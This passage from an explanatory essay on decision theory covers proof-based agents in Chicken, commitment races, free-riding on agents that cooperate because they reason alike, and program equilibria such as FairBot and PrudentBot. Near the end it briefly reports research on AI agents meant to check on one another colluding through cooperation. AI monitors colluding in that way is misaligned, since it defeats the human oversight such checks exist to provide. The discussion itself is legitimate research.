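G(*a*) = max { *u* : the agent can prove "I take *a* ⇒ my payoff ≥ *u*" }.

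The agent takes the action with the highest guarantee. In Chicken, the payoffs are again 0 each if both drivers swerve, −1 for the swerver and 5 for the other if only one swerves, and −100 each if they crash. The guarantees depend on what the agent can prove about the other driver.

| What the agent can prove about the other driver | Guarantee of swerving | Guarantee of going straight | The agent |
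|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −100 | swerves |
| Always goes straight | −1 | −100 | swerves |
| Always swerves | 0 | 5 | goes straight |
| Does the opposite of what the agent does | −1 | 5 | goes straight |
| Runs the same program as the agent | 0 | −100 | swerves |

The agent goes straight if it can prove that the other driver would then swerve, which lets it exploit drivers who give way. Otherwise it swerves, so a driver who refuses to give way can exploit it.

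Another commenter asked what a human should do against this agent, which could easily simulate her. She should go straight. The agent will work this out, see that swerving guarantees it more, and swerve, so she gets 5. She would win this game even if the agent couldn't predict her, because it also swerves when it can prove nothing. But in the demand game she has to be predictable. An agent that can prove nothing about her demand is guaranteed only $0 whatever it writes, so it has no particular reason to write $1.

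Her plan depends on the agent's axioms being consistent. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including the false statement that she will swerve, so an agent that relied on them might drive straight into her. The agent uses the standard axioms of arithmetic, which she can reasonably trust. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent. She can therefore predict the agent better than it can predict itself, as its proposer conceded.

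### Why the agent must not know its own choice

An agent of this kind has to stay ignorant of its own choice, because that knowledge can lead to absurd decisions. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains why, using the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The agent looks for proofs of statements like "if I take the $10, I get $10", then takes the option with the higher proven payoff.

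The trouble starts if the agent knows the order in which it will find its proofs:

1. Suppose it were provable that the agent takes the $5.
2. The statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" would then be provable too, because in logic any "if" statement with a false first half counts as true.
3. If the agent finds that proof before the sensible one, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
4. The agent has therefore shown that if it provably takes the $5, it does take the $5.
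5. By a result called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the agent proves that it takes the $5, and takes it.

Nesov's remedy was to have the agent first check whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action at once. If the agent's axioms are sound, meaning they prove only true statements, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make its conclusion false. People in the field call this "playing chicken with the universe". Benson-Tilsen doesn't find the remedy wholly satisfactory, since it seems to sabotage the agent's self-knowledge, but also proves that something like it is unavoidable for a class of simple proof-searching agents. These agents are guaranteed the best result only if they check the highest conceivable payoff first, for every action.

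The agent in Chicken has a similar safeguard, because it always takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it could prove that it would swerve, it could also prove that going straight would earn it a million. It would then go straight, so it would have proved something false from its axioms.

These precautions keep the agent from treating its own action as settled, but it can still prove what the other driver will do and treat that as settled, which is how the human in Chicken beats it.

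People are still looking for better agents of this type. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, November 2026) calls the behaviour of one such agent, modal UDT, weird and tries a different design for programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Each program looks for a proof of "I should cooperate" and a proof of "I should defect" at the same time, and acts on whichever it finds first. This attempt failed because the search either ended in cooperation or ran forever, so the program never concluded that it should defect.

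### Can a clever agent turn itself into a rock?

If a simple driver beats the proof-based agent, a clever driver may want to become simple. He could remove his ability to respond, so that he always goes straight.

The commenter who proposed the proof-based agent first argued that this wouldn't work. An updateless agent should swerve for a madman who was always going to go straight. A smart driver who becomes a madman to exploit this is different, because he decided by thinking about what the agent would do. If the agent's policy is to crash into formerly smart madmen, a driver who foresees the crash will stay sane.

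The policy could be worthwhile even if it might fail. Suppose a driver who stays sane gets 0, and one who goes mad gets 5 if the agent swerves and −100 if it doesn't. Going mad is then worthwhile only if the driver thinks the chance of a crash is below 5/105, or about 4.8%.

The agent the commenter then defined does not have this policy. The commenter considered a driver who goes straight exactly when the agent would swerve for a madman. The agent would, so this driver goes straight. The agent has no proof that he would give way, so it swerves for him too, and he gains 5 from having studied it. To crash into him instead, the agent would have to stick to a policy even after proving that he won't swerve. The other commenter objected that this requires logical updatelessness, which nobody knew how to achieve in general.

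Dai and Nesov had discussed such disguises ten years earlier. Dai imagined a player that rewrites itself so that opponents who read its code can't tell it from an agent that was always simple. Nesov answered that others could still infer that a simple-looking agent probably came from such a plot. The possibility of disguise may also make genuinely simple agents less credible. Nesov concluded that imitators would have to settle among themselves who gets to look like what, since there is limited room for players who move first.

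### How many rocks are in disguise?

The number of disguised rocks depends on how their target treats rocks. In a small model, a target plays the demand game once against each of 100 opponents. Ten are natural rocks, which always demand $9. The other 90 are strategists who know the target's policy. Each strategist can either split the money evenly with the target or become a rock that also demands $9.

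| Target's policy towards demands of $9 | Strategists who become rocks | Target's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always give in | 90 | $100 |
| Always refuse | 0 | $450 |
| Refuse if it recognises a disguise (half the time), otherwise give in | 0 | $460 |

If the target always gives in, every strategist becomes a rock, since $9 is better than $5, and the target gets $1 from each of the 100 opponents. If the target always refuses, the strategists have no reason to change, so the target gets $5 from each of them and nothing from the natural rocks.

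A target that refuses meets only natural rocks, which it could never have deterred, so each refusal seems to lose $1 for nothing. These refusals cost it $10 in total, but the policy of refusing earns it $360 more from the strategists than giving in would.

The result changes if natural rocks are common enough. If they make up a share *n* of all opponents, the target earns $1 per game by always giving in and an average of 5(1 − *n*) dollars by always refusing. Refusing is better only when *n* is below 80%. This is the earlier condition on undeterrable threats, *b*/(*a* + *b*) < *x*/*L*. Compared with an even split, giving in costs $4 (*x*) and refusing costs $5 (*L*).

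In Chicken the limit is much lower. Suppose strategists who don't imitate rocks swerve, as the target does, so that both get 0. A target that swerves for every rock loses 1 each time, while one that never swerves for rocks loses 100 against each natural rock. Never swerving for rocks is then better only if natural rocks make up less than 1% of opponents. If they make up more, strategists can safely imitate them, because the target does better by swerving.

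The policy in the last row of the table does best because the target can recognise some disguises. A strategist who becomes a rock has a 50% chance of getting $9, worth $4.50 on average, so he would rather have the certain $5. No strategist becomes a rock, and the target can accept $1 from each natural rock. A strategist gains from disguise only if more than five ninths of disguised rocks, about 56%, go unrecognised. In Chicken, more than 95% would have to go unrecognised, because a driver whose disguise fails loses 100. So the target doesn't need to be very good at recognising disguises, provided that it never mistakes a natural rock for a disguised one and that strategists know how it will respond.

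### Refusing to predict the other side

An agent might instead protect itself by settling on its commitment before it finds out what its counterpart will do. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes this for artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe, which can't communicate but may be able to simulate one another. If an ASI simulates the other only after committing, any threat it discovers comes too late to change what it will do.

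The post's author thought an agent had to commit before reading the other side's commitment, and before thinking for so long that the other side could no longer simulate it, but neither deadline seemed urgent. The author also thought that rocks would have no power over such agents, because an intelligent being gains nothing by becoming a rock if others commit before they look at it. Any other rock is either too stupid to matter or the creation of a more intelligent being, in which case the agent is negotiating with that creator.

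Two agents that commit without looking may still ask for too much between them. The post suggests a rule for limiting the damage when they share a pie. Suppose that each commits to taking 51%. Each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is the share each ends up with,

*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 47. The overlap costs each of them 3 points compared with an even split. If both ask for *D* percent, the same rule leaves each with 200 − 3*D* percent. At 60% each keeps only 20%, and at two thirds nothing is left.

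The author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to keep the overlap small. But guessing well requires some prediction of the other agent, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. Even an agent that avoids simulation may not stay ignorant, because it can sometimes prove what a program will do without running it.

The author soon had such doubts, and in a note dated 13 April 2025 put the proposal's chance of working at 75%. It would fail if either side, while deciding what to commit to, accidentally imagined the other accurately enough to be influenced by it. By 16 April the author had found another flaw, described as potentially fatal, and no longer claimed that refusing to simulate makes outside influence easy to resist. The author now claimed only that the sharing rule might keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

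### Should an agent give in to natural rocks?

The flaw comes from an exception that an agent might reasonably add to its commitment. It could refuse rocks except those that became rocks without foreseeing the exception. These include natural rocks and any intelligent agent that turned itself into a rock on a hunch, without thinking about how its target would respond. The exception didn't influence any of these rocks, so adding it can't have created more of them, and the agent gets a little from each instead of nothing.

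Suppose that 20 of the 90 strategists in the model become rocks on a hunch. A target that refuses all rocks gets $5 from each of the other 70 strategists, or $350. A target that makes the exception also gets $1 from each of the 30 rocks, for a total of $380. The 20 strategists who acted on a hunch now get $9 each, while the 70 who thought about the target get $5 each, so becoming a rock is again a winning strategy, as long as the agent doing it doesn't know that it is.

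A commenter on the post argued instead that refusing a rock's demand works because it punishes the earlier decision to be unfair, even if the agent that made the decision no longer exists. If most rocks were once unfair agents whose pasts are perfectly hidden, others will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them, so the disguise will stop working.

For this to work, an agent's refusal would have to influence agents too simple to simulate the agent refusing. The post says that influence seemed impossible at first, but allows that a complex mind may make its decisions using simpler algorithms, some of which a simpler mind could imagine and respond to.

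Refusal might also influence simple agents through whatever process produces them. If agents act on such hunches because similar hunches paid off in the past, a general policy of refusing rocks will make the hunches rarer, even though nobody who has one thinks about the policy. If the hunches are accidents, refusing doesn't prevent them and costs the target $1 each time. An agent that can't tell which kind of hunch it faces has to rely on its prior.

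An agent that refuses to predict others may also miss chances to cooperate safely. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) is about artificial agents that influence one another without communicating or having any causal contact. A commenter took the results as evidence that language models are inclined to cooperate with others that reason as they do, but added that cooperation between different models would also take other, possibly quite advanced, abilities. A model without them may expect others to cooperate and be exploited instead, and the commenter saw some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable in this way. An agent that deliberately avoids predicting its counterpart takes a similar risk.

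### No theory does best against every opponent

Whatever theory of choice an agent follows, it may have to lose to some simple, predictable agents. Dai's post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists problems that updateless decision theory raises but has not solved, several of them about games. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of learning agents, argued that nobody should expect a theory that does best in every game.

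Kosoy's argument uses the game of Chicken. An agent following any sane theory swerves for a rock that always goes straight, because nothing the agent does can make the rock swerve and the only alternative is a crash. Suppose there were an ideal theory that led to a single outcome in every game. Two agents following it would have to treat each other alike, perhaps by using a shared coin toss to decide who goes straight. With the payoffs used here, 5 for going straight and −1 for swerving, each would average 2. A rock would get 5 against one of these agents, so it would do better against a follower of the ideal theory than another follower would.

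Changing the theory so that its followers crash into rocks would remove this advantage, but they would then lose 100 whenever they met a natural rock, instead of the 1 they would lose by swerving.

Rocks have an advantage only when they are rare. In a population where a share *r* of drivers are rocks and the rest follow the ideal theory, a rock averages 5 − 105*r*, because it sometimes meets another rock and crashes. A follower of the theory averages 2 − 3*r*. The two averages are equal when *r* is 1/34, so rocks do better only when they make up less than about 3% of the population.

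Dai did not think the rock raised the same puzzle as the problems on the list. A rock is not a decision theory, so losing to a rock doesn't show that a rival theory is better. Dai was more troubled by a case where a causal agent seems to have good reason not to become updateless.

Kosoy's own agents can be more or less like rocks. Each starts by aiming for the highest payoff it could get and gradually lowers its aim until it reaches a payoff that the other agents will let it have. How quickly it does so depends partly on its prior. In Chicken, an agent that lowers its aim slowly gets to go straight more often against one that lowers it quickly. But in a prisoner's dilemma, two agents that lower their aims at very different speeds can end up defecting against each other. Kosoy concluded that there is no best prior, because an agent does better in the environments to which its prior gives more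 weight.

In a comment on Demski's post, cousin_it had similarly argued that the best player of a game with several players depends on which other players exist. Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone. But an agent alone in an uncertain world can at least work out the best choice given its uncertainty, and Demski wanted an equally clear way to think about games, which updateless decision theory didn't provide.

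## Can others free-ride on agents that cooperate because they reason alike?

One of the main attractions of updateless and functional decision theory (FDT) is that agents that follow them can cooperate with one another where causal agents can't. Dai noticed that a different kind of agent can profit from this cooperation without contributing to it, and found this more troubling than the case of the rock.

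### Why agents that reason alike cooperate

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so a causal agent defects.

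Suppose instead that both players follow FDT and know this about each other. Each treats its choice as the output of a procedure that the other player is running on the same problem. If the procedure outputs "cooperate", both get 3, and if it outputs "defect", both get 1. Neither player can defect while the other cooperates, which is the outcome that tempts a causal agent, so both cooperate.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players aren't exact copies. If the partner makes the same choice with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives an example with other payoffs in which 80% agreement is enough. Topper adds that an FDT agent defects, as a causal agent would, against a partner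 whose choice doesn't depend on the agent's own. A defector therefore gains nothing from FDT agents that recognise it.

### Two of a kind and an outsider

Dai's problem is called 2TDT-1CDT. Two of its three players follow timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky developed, and the third is a causal agent. Two players, drawn at random, play a single prisoner's dilemma. They know what kinds of agent are taking part, but not which of the others they are facing.

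A TDT agent is equally likely to face the other TDT agent or the causal agent, who will defect. If the TDT agents cooperate, they get 3 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 1.5. If they defect, everyone defects and they get 1. So the TDT agents cooperate, and the causal agent, whose partner is always a TDT agent, defects and gets 5.

If the causal agent openly converted to TDT, all three players would cooperate and get 3 each, which is 2 less than the causal agent gets by not converting. In Dai's original 2009 version, someone designs the third player, and the two TDT agents read its code before the draw. With the payoffs used here, the designer gets 5 by submitting a causal program and 3 by submitting a TDT program, so even a designer who follows TDT should submit the causal one. Dai saw this as a counterexample to the claim that a TDT agent would never want to replace its own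 decision theory.

The outsider's advantage shrinks as outsiders become more common. In a large population where a share *s* of players are outsiders, TDT agents average 3(1 − *s*) if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so they cooperate as long as *s* is below two thirds. Below that threshold, an outsider averages 5(1 − *s*) + *s*, or 5 − 4*s*.

| Share of outsiders | TDT agents | Average for a TDT agent | Average for an outsider |
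|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| 25% | cooperate | 2.25 | 4 |
| 50% | cooperate | 1.5 | 3 |
| 60% | cooperate | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Above 66.7% | defect | 1 | 1 |

While the TDT agents cooperate, an outsider always does better than they do, by 2 − *s*. Once outsiders make up more than half of the population, each of them gets less than the 3 that everyone would get if all the outsiders converted. But an outsider who converts alone makes itself worse off, so the outsiders face something like a prisoner's dilemma among themselves.

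### Should the mutant stay a mutant?

Dai later gave an evolutionary version. In a group of TDT agents, a random mutation turns one member into a causal agent. Everyone learns that this has happened, but not to whom. The members then play prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. If the group has 101 members, each TDT agent has a 1% chance of facing the mutant, so the TDT agents go on cooperating. Their average payoff is 2.97, while the mutant gets 5. If higher payoffs lead to more offspring, causal agents will multiply until they make up two thirds of the group and cooperation ends.

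The mutant should take great care not to become a TDT agent, delegate its decisions to a TDT program, or accidentally become correlated with the others. Dai did not think this proved TDT wrong, but asked how we could know that we aren't in the mutant's position. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai also asked how updateless decision theory can count as a clear advance if a causal agent seems to have good reason not to adopt it.

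A commenter there replied that the problem isn't serious, because it is a special case of something more general. The commenter argued that you always have an advantage if others think they are correlated with you and you know they aren't, much as you do if you know you can get away with cheating when everyone else thinks they can't.

This explains where the outsider's gain comes from, although the TDT agents in Dai's problem have no false beliefs. They know exactly how likely they are to meet an outsider, and they cooperate because 1.5 is more than 1. The outsider gains because they can't tell the players apart. The reply also leaves Dai's question open, since it accepts that the outsider does better by not converting.

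Whether the outsider exploits the others depends on why it defects. A causal agent would defect whatever it expected its partner to do, so its gain doesn't come from predicting what the others will do. But a designer who submits a causal program because she foresees that the TDT agents will cooperate gets 5 instead of 3, while their average falls from 3 to 1.5. She exploits them by the standard used here, and so does a mutant that declines to convert for the same reason.

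*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* suggests why updateless decision theory gives no protection here. When all players have the same goals, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to follow the theory, so no player can gain by being the only one to change. If Dai's three players all cared about their total payoff, the outsider would want to cooperate too, because two cooperators get 6 between them, while a defector and a cooperator get 5. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma the players have different goals, so the result doesn't apply. Kosoy's learning agents have no single answer to Dai's problem either, since their priors affect who cooperates.

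### Can the others deter free-riders?

Yudkowsky asked Dai what would happen if the TDT agents defected whenever a designer submitted a causal program. The designer would then get 1 for a causal program and 3 for a TDT program, so she would submit the TDT program. Another participant objected that this deters only outsiders who respond to incentives. If a causal agent arises through a random mutation, as in Dai's evolutionary version, punishing it would not prevent the next one.

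The TDT agents' best policy depends on how many designers respond to it. Suppose that a share *u* of designers submit a causal program regardless, and the rest submit whichever program earns more. If the TDT agents tolerate outsiders, every designer submits a causal program, and the TDT agents average 1.5. If they defect whenever there is an outsider, they get 1 when the designer doesn't respond and 3 when she does, so they average 3 − 2*u*. Deterrence is better when *u* is below 75%. The condition on undeterrable threats, *b*/(*a* + *b*) < *x*/*L*, gives the same limit, because compared with a game in which everyone cooperates, the TDT agents lose 1.5 (*x*) by tolerating an outsider and 2 (*L*) by defecting.

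This assumes that the TDT agents settle on their policy first. A designer might instead resolve to submit a causal program whatever the TDT agents do, leaving them to choose between 1.5 and 1. Yudkowsky considered it an open problem who gets to act first in such cases.

TDT agents may also be tempted to free-ride. If one reasons that the others will cooperate and that it can therefore defect, the others will reason the same way, and everyone will get 1. Yudkowsky thought an agent could get away with defecting only if its reasons were really unusual.

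A small group whose members reason like one another, but not like everyone else, has more to gain. Suppose everyone outside the group will cooperate anyway. If the group makes up a share *g* of the population, its members average 3 if they cooperate and 5(1 − *g*) + *g* = 5 − 4*g* if they defect, so the group gains by defecting if it is less than half of the population. But Yudkowsky pointed out that if all small groups reason this way, they are one large group. He compared being uncorrelated with others to a non-renewable resource, and suggested that AI designers should at least avoid correlating their systems with larger groups than they already belong to. He also said he wouldn't try such things in real life with his understanding at the time.

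### When players can partly recognise each other

Outsiders do much worse if the other players have some idea of whom they are facing. Topper simulated a population that began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, with the defectors representing causal agents. Mutual cooperation gave each player 7 and mutual defection gave each 4, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got 1. Before each game, players received a signal of their partner's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents combined this signal with how common each type was to estimate whom they were facing. At the start, they cooperated only if the signal indicated another FDT agent.

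In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. Types with higher scores reproduced more, and FDT agents took over. They also did well in all six runs with random payoffs and in a run where defectors began with a large majority. In that run, they depended on occasional mutations to become common enough to find one another.

When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than the defectors. They started to do better than the defectors when it was right about 65% of the time.

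Topper concludes that FDT agents never do worse than causal agents in this game, because they cooperate only when doing so raises their own expected payoff. Dai's problem shows why this doesn't follow. Cooperation can raise an agent's own payoff while raising a defector's even more, and evolution depends on relative payoffs.

The same can happen with Topper's payoffs if there is no signal. Suppose a share *f* of the population are FDT agents and the rest are defectors. FDT agents average 1 + 6*f* if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, so they cooperate when they are in the majority. The defectors then average 4 + 6*f*, which is 3 more than the FDT agents. Topper's tests of weak signals started with equal numbers of all three types, so FDT agents were only a third of the population at that point.

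### Programs that read each other

A more thorough remedy is to let players inspect each other's decision procedures. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would get more by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

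*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. But CliqueBot also defects against programs that would behave exactly as it does and differ only in how they are written.

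In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues described programs that avoid this by looking for proofs about what the other program will do. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is less obvious that two FairBots will cooperate, since each seems to be waiting for the other. They do so because of Löb's theorem, which also led the agent in the earlier example to take $5 instead of $10:

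1. Let *A* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If *A* is provable, FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so *A* will be true.
3. FairBot's axioms are strong enough to prove step 2 from its code.
4. By Löb's theorem, those axioms also prove *A*.
5. FairBot therefore finds a proof of *A* and cooperates.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues' other program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5, while the cooperator gets 0. FairBot and other copies of PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. PrudentBot uses slightly stronger axioms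 for the second test, because proving that a program will defect can require proving that its search for a proof will fail. This can't be proved in ordinary arithmetic without adding the assumption that arithmetic is consistent.

If Dai's three players could read each other's code, and the two TDT agents behaved like PrudentBot, each TDT agent would get 3 against the other and 1 against the outsider, for an average of 2. The outsider would get only 1, but it would get 3 if it behaved like PrudentBot too, so it would now have a reason to switch.

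FairBot and PrudentBot can search for proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Duclaux and colleagues study DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit is high enough. Another program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. The paper also shows that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

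The proof works by exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, which turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Cooperating by default leaves CupodBot open to exploitation. Two CupodBots don't even cooperate with each other, because each finds a proof that the other will defect. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

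### Putting up with a visible free-rider

Reading each other's code works well for pairs, but in larger groups cooperators may keep cooperating even when they can see that another player will defect. In a three-player version of the dilemma, a player who cooperates gives 3 to each of the other two and gets nothing for itself, while a player who defects gets 2. Three TDT agents all cooperate and get 6 each. If two TDT agents meet a defector, they still cooperate, because each gets 3 from the other and would get only 2 if they both defected. The defector gets 8: 3 from each of them and 2 from defecting.

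Suppose these payoffs are numbers of offspring and players meet at random. A population of TDT agents and defectors then settles at half of each, and everyone averages 3.5 instead of the 6 they would get if all were TDT agents. Free-riders can make up an even larger share with other payoffs. If cooperating gives 201 to each of the others and defecting gives 200 to oneself, the population settles at 100 defectors for every TDT agent.

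A three-player CliqueBot, which cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots, eventually displaces both the TDT agents and the defectors. Two CliqueBots that meet a defector get 2 each instead of the 3 they could have had, but the defector gets 2 instead of 8. The TDT agents lose ground even though they are doing what they set out to do, which in this game is to have as many offspring as they can. Shutting out free-riders would leave them with fewer offspring whenever they met one. If they cared about all their later descendants, they would have reason to be as strict with defectors as CliqueBot is.

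### What if programs are only partly visible?

Real players can seldom read each other's full decision procedure. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be, rather than the opponent's code. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, so a higher α means a more cautious program. The level of transparency, *t*, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

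The paper tests eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, and unconditional cooperators and defectors. Under full transparency, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but all the simulated populations ended up cooperating. In most of them, DupocBot survived alongside unconditional cooperators, which get the same payoff as DupocBot when there are no defectors.

Under partial transparency, cooperation appears abruptly once programs can see enough of each other. With α at 0.8, every equilibrium consists of mutual defection when *t* is 0.47. When *t* is 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more transparency:

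| Caution (α) | Information about the opponent | Lowest transparency (*t*) with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Its code | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Its behaviour | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | Its behaviour | 0.48 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

At low transparency, some populations are exceptions and cycle without settling down. The sharp thresholds also depend on an unproven assumption about how long a proof must be to show that another proof search will fail. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

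Partial transparency also reduces DupocBot's protection. The adapted program can still prove how each of its possible opponents would behave, but it may assign too little probability to the one it is actually facing. A defector that looks enough like a cooperative program can then exploit it. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with artificial agents that are supposed to check on one another, where cooperation would be collusion. The designer of such a system may benefit if less transparent programs cooperate less.

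The paper also proves that transparency makes no difference if players can still hide their choices. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever choice the player wants. Pure equilibria, in which players don't randomise between programs, then have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect.

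Dai's TDT agents cooperate even though they can't tell each other from the outsider. Their cooperation is consistent with this result, because an equilibrium in this sense assumes that one player can switch programs while the other's stays the same. A TDT agent doesn't think it can defect while others like it cooperate, because their choices come from the same procedure. The outsider's choice comes from a different procedure, so it can defect alone, and the others have no way to tell.

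## Why do agents rush to commit, and what does it cost them?

Programs that can read each other can settle a prisoner's dilemma, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Chicken and the demand game are harder, because each player wants the other to give way, but both lose if neither does. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls these bargaining problems and sees no guarantee that more capable agents will solve them, since other agents, rather than nature, pose them. The player who commits first can often win outright, so both have a reason to hurry.

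### Bullies that are also cowards

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) set out the argument that gave commitment races their name. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. If someone has maliciously left such an agent with only bad options, it picks the best of them.

1. Agents of this kind are bullies. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.
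2. They are also cowards. They give in to credible threats, unless doing so would invite so many more threats that resisting is cheaper.
3. An agent that commits first can therefore control what a later one does. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.
4. Each agent can foresee this, so each wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.
5. The earlier an agent commits, the less it knows. It may bind itself to something it would have rejected after more thought, or to something that clashes with a commitment it hasn't heard of.

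When little is at stake, reputation is usually enough to stop step 2. A child who expects to meet the same bully every day may refuse to hand over a dollar of lunch money. But Kokotajlo argues that the first to commit can keep the advantage even in repeated games. He cites the folk theorem, a standard result about games without a fixed end, which says that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. Two players who divide $10 every day could settle on $9 and $1 forever if both expect that a player who rejects this split will get nothing for a long time. Many other splits are stable for the same reason, and the player who commits first gets to choose among them.

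Kokotajlo writes that becoming updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". Such agents therefore have a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible. But an agent that hurries may be stuck with a poor prior.

### How thinking can lose the race

The race to commit runs in logical time, so an agent can win it with a commitment it hasn't made yet. Suppose Ann and Bob will play Chicken next year. Ann works out today, from what she knows of Bob, that he will lock his steering wheel in March. She could still lock hers first. But if she treats his decision as settled, she expects to lose 100 by locking hers and only 1 by swerving, so she plans to swerve and Bob wins.

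Ann lost by thinking about Bob, without spying on him or being threatened. Kokotajlo describes agents as learning about one another, each on its own timeline, and submitting to whatever commitments they have learned of so far. An agent that understands this has a reason to commit before it thinks much about its rivals. The pressure to do so is greatest when others can follow its thoughts, because then it can't pretend to have committed.

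Kokotajlo compares a commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. Suppose the pot starts at $4 and doubles with each pass, and whoever ends the game takes three quarters. The first player can take $3 now. If she passes and the other player ends the game, she gets a quarter of $8, or $2. At every turn, a player who expects the other to stop next does better by stopping first. If the game has a known last turn, the players can apply this reasoning backwards from that turn to the start, so the first player stops at once. After six passes, even the smaller share would be $64. Agents in a commitment race would likewise all benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each gains by committing a little before the others.

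Kokotajlo expects the advantage of being early to make even intelligent agents commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, though they will weigh it against the value of further thought. They may be very wise later and still be bound by what they decided before that.

### When both sides want to move first

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski found the same pressure within updateless decision theory (UDT). Demski describes an updateless agent as wanting to move first in every game, so that everyone else has to adapt to its rules, and also wanting to know how everyone else will react, so that it can choose the best rules. Against an updateful opponent it can do both. But when two updateless agents meet, they enter what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which each tries to work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own without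 letting what it finds influence it.

The race also makes the decision harder. In Chicken, a driver has two actions. If she chooses a response to each of the other driver's two actions, she has four policies to compare. If she responds to each of his four policies, she has 16, and if she responds to each of his 16, she has 65,536. But to be earlier in logical time, she has to decide quickly, and simply enough for others to predict her decision. Demski concludes that two people who try to settle their policies early have the same problem as two people who choose actions late, but with more options and less time.

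Two such agents also can't always predict each other. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) illustrates this with ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Two players jump and land on one foot, and the first tries to match the second's foot while the second tries to avoid a match. Suppose two robots play it without randomising and can see each other's programs. If the first could predict the second in time, they would match, and if the second could predict the first in time, they wouldn't. So at least one of them must fail to predict the other, even though it can see the other's whole program.

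Gibbard also discusses the rule of acting as if one moved first. A player who follows it judges each strategy by how things would go if the opponent foresaw it and gave the best reply. Two drivers who both follow this rule in Chicken crash. Gibbard thinks the rule is tempting because people confuse two statements:

- "If I am going to go straight, he expects me to."
- "If I were to go straight, he would expect it and swerve."

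A driver can reasonably believe the first if she is sure that both drivers know what it is rational to do, but the second doesn't follow. Gibbard compares her to someone who is good at arithmetic and has won two prizes, of $58 and $67, which she can collect only by marking the correct total on a form. The prizewinner can truly say that if she is going to mark $130, the total is $130, because she doesn't make mistakes. But she can't raise the total from $125 by marking $130.

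An updateless agent can sometimes defend the second statement. If the other driver accurately predicts the agent's policy and adapts to it, he would have swerved had that policy been to go straight. He wouldn't have if he is another updateless agent who decides without considering the first agent's policy. Whether to commit depends on how likely the other driver is to adapt.

### How sure must an agent be that the other will yield?

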